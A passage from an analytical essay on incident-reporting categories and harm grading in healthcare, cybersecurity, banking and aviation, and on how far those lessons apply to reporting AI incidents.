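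WHO also offers a much shorter list of essential facts for a report, the Minimal Information Model, with severity of harm as a key component. But according to *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, existing systems for primary care defined severity in very different ways and generally neglected psychological harm.

Researchers have reanalysed old reports using schemes built on WHO's classification. For *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, they applied one such scheme to 1,000 reports about injectable medicines for dying patients. Because the reports included free text as well as labels, the researchers were able to change the original harm grade when the text described harm to the patient or family that the grade did not reflect.

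The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality produces the US equivalent, the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and questions for reporting incidents and near misses. Using them is voluntary under federal law. Hospitals can send their reports to specialised patient safety organisations, and a 2005 law keeps this information confidential and largely out of court. Because the same law also encouraged common categories, a before-and-after comparison could not show whether the categories or the legal protection had helped.

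### England's harm grades

England's National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 and graded incidents as no harm, low harm, moderate harm, severe harm or death. Reporting severe harm and death became mandatory in June 2010, while other reports remained voluntary, according to *A cross-sectional mixed methods study protocol to generate learning*. NHS England (2019) wanted common grades to make local data consistent, so that incidents could be compared and learned from nationally, but it acknowledged that staff could find grading difficult.

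Between 2021 and 2024, England moved to a new recording system. The new system kept the old one's levels of harm but renamed "death" as "fatal" and clarified some definitions. The table shows average monthly incidents from NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* for the periods when each system was dominant.

| Physical harm | Old system, January 2021 to September 2023 | New system, July to December 2024 | Change |
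|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

The recorded number of incidents that killed patients more than doubled, but NHS England thinks a real increase is unlikely. Under the old system, hospitals uploaded reports in batches and could check the harm grades first, while the new system receives reports immediately. Many staff were unfamiliar with the new system, and a different mix of organisations was using it. The new system can also record several patients per incident, and NHS England counted the most serious harm among them, which may have raised some grades.

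The rise in fatal incidents is the most surprising, since death is usually the easiest harm to identify. But a reporter has to decide whether the incident caused the death, and many hospital patients are already very ill.

Smaller studies confirm that grading is inconsistent. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues gave nine scenarios to 287 nurses at two hospitals. Kappa for the nurses' agreement on the degree of harm was 0.21, somewhat lower than for severity in the MIT pilot on AI incidents.

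In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, GPs reviewing 3,447 cases agreed 92.9 percent of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12, probably in part because avoidable harm was rare. The GPs and the research team agreed on only 69 percent of another 335 cases. The GPs often saw harm where the researchers saw poor care but no harm.

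Inconsistent grades can still be useful. NHS England uses them to decide which reports clinicians should review first. If a nurse grades a moderate injury as severe, a clinician may read the report sooner than necessary, which does little damage. The same mistake matters more if someone uses the totals to decide which hospital is most dangerous.

### Whether reporting made hospitals safer

England's health regulator used reporting rates to assess hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether this was valid. They collected almost 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts over ten years. For 2011, they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other measures of its performance.

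Reporting rates had almost no correlation (−0.01) with mortality after adjustment for how ill the patients were. They also had no significant association with patient satisfaction. The results for lawsuits are unclear because, according to the abstract, hospitals with more reports had fewer claims, but the regression tables show no significant link between claims and overall reporting, and a positive link between claims and reported harm.

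Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess hospital safety. A high rate can mean that a hospital has many incidents or that its staff are unusually willing to report them, and these effects may cancel out. NHS England (2022) similarly advises that an increase in reports generally reflects a better reporting culture, and that a decrease doesn't mean care has become safer.

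This doesn't prove that reporting is useless, because mortality is a crude measure of safety and about 70 percent of the reported incidents caused no harm. A hospital could use its reports to prevent many falls and medication errors without noticeably changing its death rate. England's national system also used reports to issue safety warnings. These could have helped every hospital, including those that reported little, so a comparison between hospitals would miss this benefit.

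A systematic review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, found little evidence that reporting systems were better than other methods at identifying hazards. Reporting had helped to improve how hospitals delivered care, but there was little evidence that it had improved patients' outcomes.

One explanation is that many reports lead to no action. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3 percent of processed reports included written recommendations for preventing a recurrence. Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* argues that healthcare copied incident reporting from aviation badly. The hope was that one hospital's report would prompt checks at others, just as the discovery of a defective wire in one type of aircraft can lead airlines everywhere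 to check the same wire. Instead, hospitals collected huge numbers of reports without an equally good way to investigate them and act on the findings.

### Cybersecurity's overlapping rules

In cybersecurity, US authorities have not fully coordinated their categories. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security reviewed the federal rules for reporting cyber incidents and counted at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates, from 22 agencies. Wei and Heim, who cite this count in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that such fragmentation makes it difficult to combine data and learn from it. It can also discourage reporting by adding work.

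The department recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident and a model form. This would let a company that had to notify several agencies reuse most of its answers. The review is good evidence that incompatible rules create extra work, but it didn't measure whether common rules would prevent attacks.

Banks have the same problem across borders. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of fields for reporting operational failures, including cyberattacks. FIRE doesn't create any new duty to report, and each country's authorities can adopt all of it, part of it or none. No results from its adoption appear to have been published, so it is too early to say whether it saves banks time or helps authorities detect problems sooner.

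There is better evidence on the duty to report. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of US state data breach laws. Requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have improved their security because they expected officials to learn of any failure.

Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies did not report cases in which thieves had taken both the data and the key needed to read it. Kesari also found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that changed their definition to close this loophole. This is the closest any of these fields comes to showing that a change in categories reduced harm. But the new definition probably worked by making more companies report, rather than by helping anyone compare incidents.

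### Separating the effect of categories

No known study separates the effect of shared categories from the effects of legal duties, confidentiality and independent investigation. The available evidence is mainly about the last three.

Howell and colleagues found more reporting at hospitals whose staff said that reports were confidential and that managers told them about changes made in response. Hospitals that punished staff for incidents had fewer reports. These correlations were weak, the strongest being 0.26, and don't establish causation. A well-run hospital may have both considerate managers and conscientious staff.

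The Aviation Safety Reporting System, aviation's best-known confidential system, suggests that protecting people who report incidents can matter a lot. NASA has run it since 1975 and has received more than two million reports. NASA removes details that could identify the person reporting, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish people. Pilots can also trust the system more easily because NASA does not regulate airlines.

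But the same approach worked poorly on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for US rail workers, modelled on the one for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted operator were not enough. Wei and Heim emphasise that the aviation regulator involved the industry from the beginning.

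Wei and Heim also point to the NTSB, which investigated the fatal Uber crash. It can't issue regulations or fines, and they think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. Independent investigators may also matter more than categories because they can find facts that no report contained. But Wei and Heim do not estimate how many accidents such investigations have prevented.

When England changed systems, the grades stayed nearly the same while the software, checks and users changed, and the recorded number of fatal incidents more than doubled. Measuring the effect of new categories would require changing the categories while holding the software, checks and users constant.

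FIRE could make such a test possible. Many countries already require banks to report serious incidents. If some adopt the format before others without changing their reporting duties or confidentiality rules, researchers could compare how quickly authorities notice a fault that affects several banks. They would have to choose the measure in advance and check that the early adopters weren't already better at detecting such faults.

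### How far the comparison applies to AI

Aviation's success is easiest to repeat in areas of AI that resemble it, and self-driving cars are the clearest case. A company knows which car was involved in an incident, which software it was running and how far its fleet has driven, and engineers can check other cars for the same fault. General-purpose AI differs in several important ways.

AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft. An aircraft type does roughly the same job everywhere, so an airline in Peru can learn from an incident in Norway. The same language model can give legal advice, write software and talk to a lonely teenager, so two incidents involving it may have little else in common.

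AI could be easier to fix than aircraft in one respect, though, because a developer can update a model used in thousands of products without sending mechanics to find a faulty wire. But Wei and Heim note that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model than ordinary security flaws. A developer can make a harmful answer rarer but can't be certain it will never recur. AI products also change so quickly that a lesson about one version may not apply to the next.

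Second, AI incidents often have no known operator with a reason to report them. Pilots use confidential reporting partly because they have licences to protect. A fraudster who clones someone's voice has nothing to gain from reporting the fraud, even confidentially. The developer may not know about the fraud, and the victim may not know which software the fraudster used.

Wei and Heim suggest that pesticides may be a better model than aircraft for incidents where many people each hold some of the evidence. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories may each know part of what happened, so the US has many connected channels for reporting pesticide injuries. AI incidents might also need separate channels for users, businesses and developers. In a European survey about faulty consumer products, 81 percent of people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider, while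 only 10 percent told a government agency. A public agency that waited for AI users to contact it would probably miss most of what they knew.

Third, measures of exposure are usually worse for AI. Airlines count flights and hospitals count admissions, while the number of risky chatbot conversations mostly has to be estimated. England's experience suggests that better measures of use would solve only part of this problem. Howell and colleagues had reliable admission figures for every trust, but reporting rates still did not identify the safer hospitals.

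Finally, AI companies may have less reason to cooperate. Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Some of aviation's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which are almost absent from the AI industry. A close relationship between AI companies and a regulator could encourage more candid reports, but it could also make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies.

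Wei and Heim recommend mandatory reports for severe harm and voluntary channels for near misses, but they do not conclude that AI should copy any one industry. They say that systems meant for learning may need to be separate from those meant to hold companies accountable. Their study covers only US examples and doesn't compare the costs of reporting with its benefits, so it can't show that reporting would be the best use of a regulator's money.

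Medicine is probably the closest match for much of AI, because its incidents also vary widely, have several causes and require difficult judgements about harm. Of the three fields, it also has the weakest evidence that shared categories and reporting made people safer, which is a reason to expect modest results in AI. Its experience suggests that extra money would help most in investigating incidents. A regulator with a large backlog of AI incident reports would probably learn more by investigating 50 of them thoroughly than by adding 50 more categories to the form.
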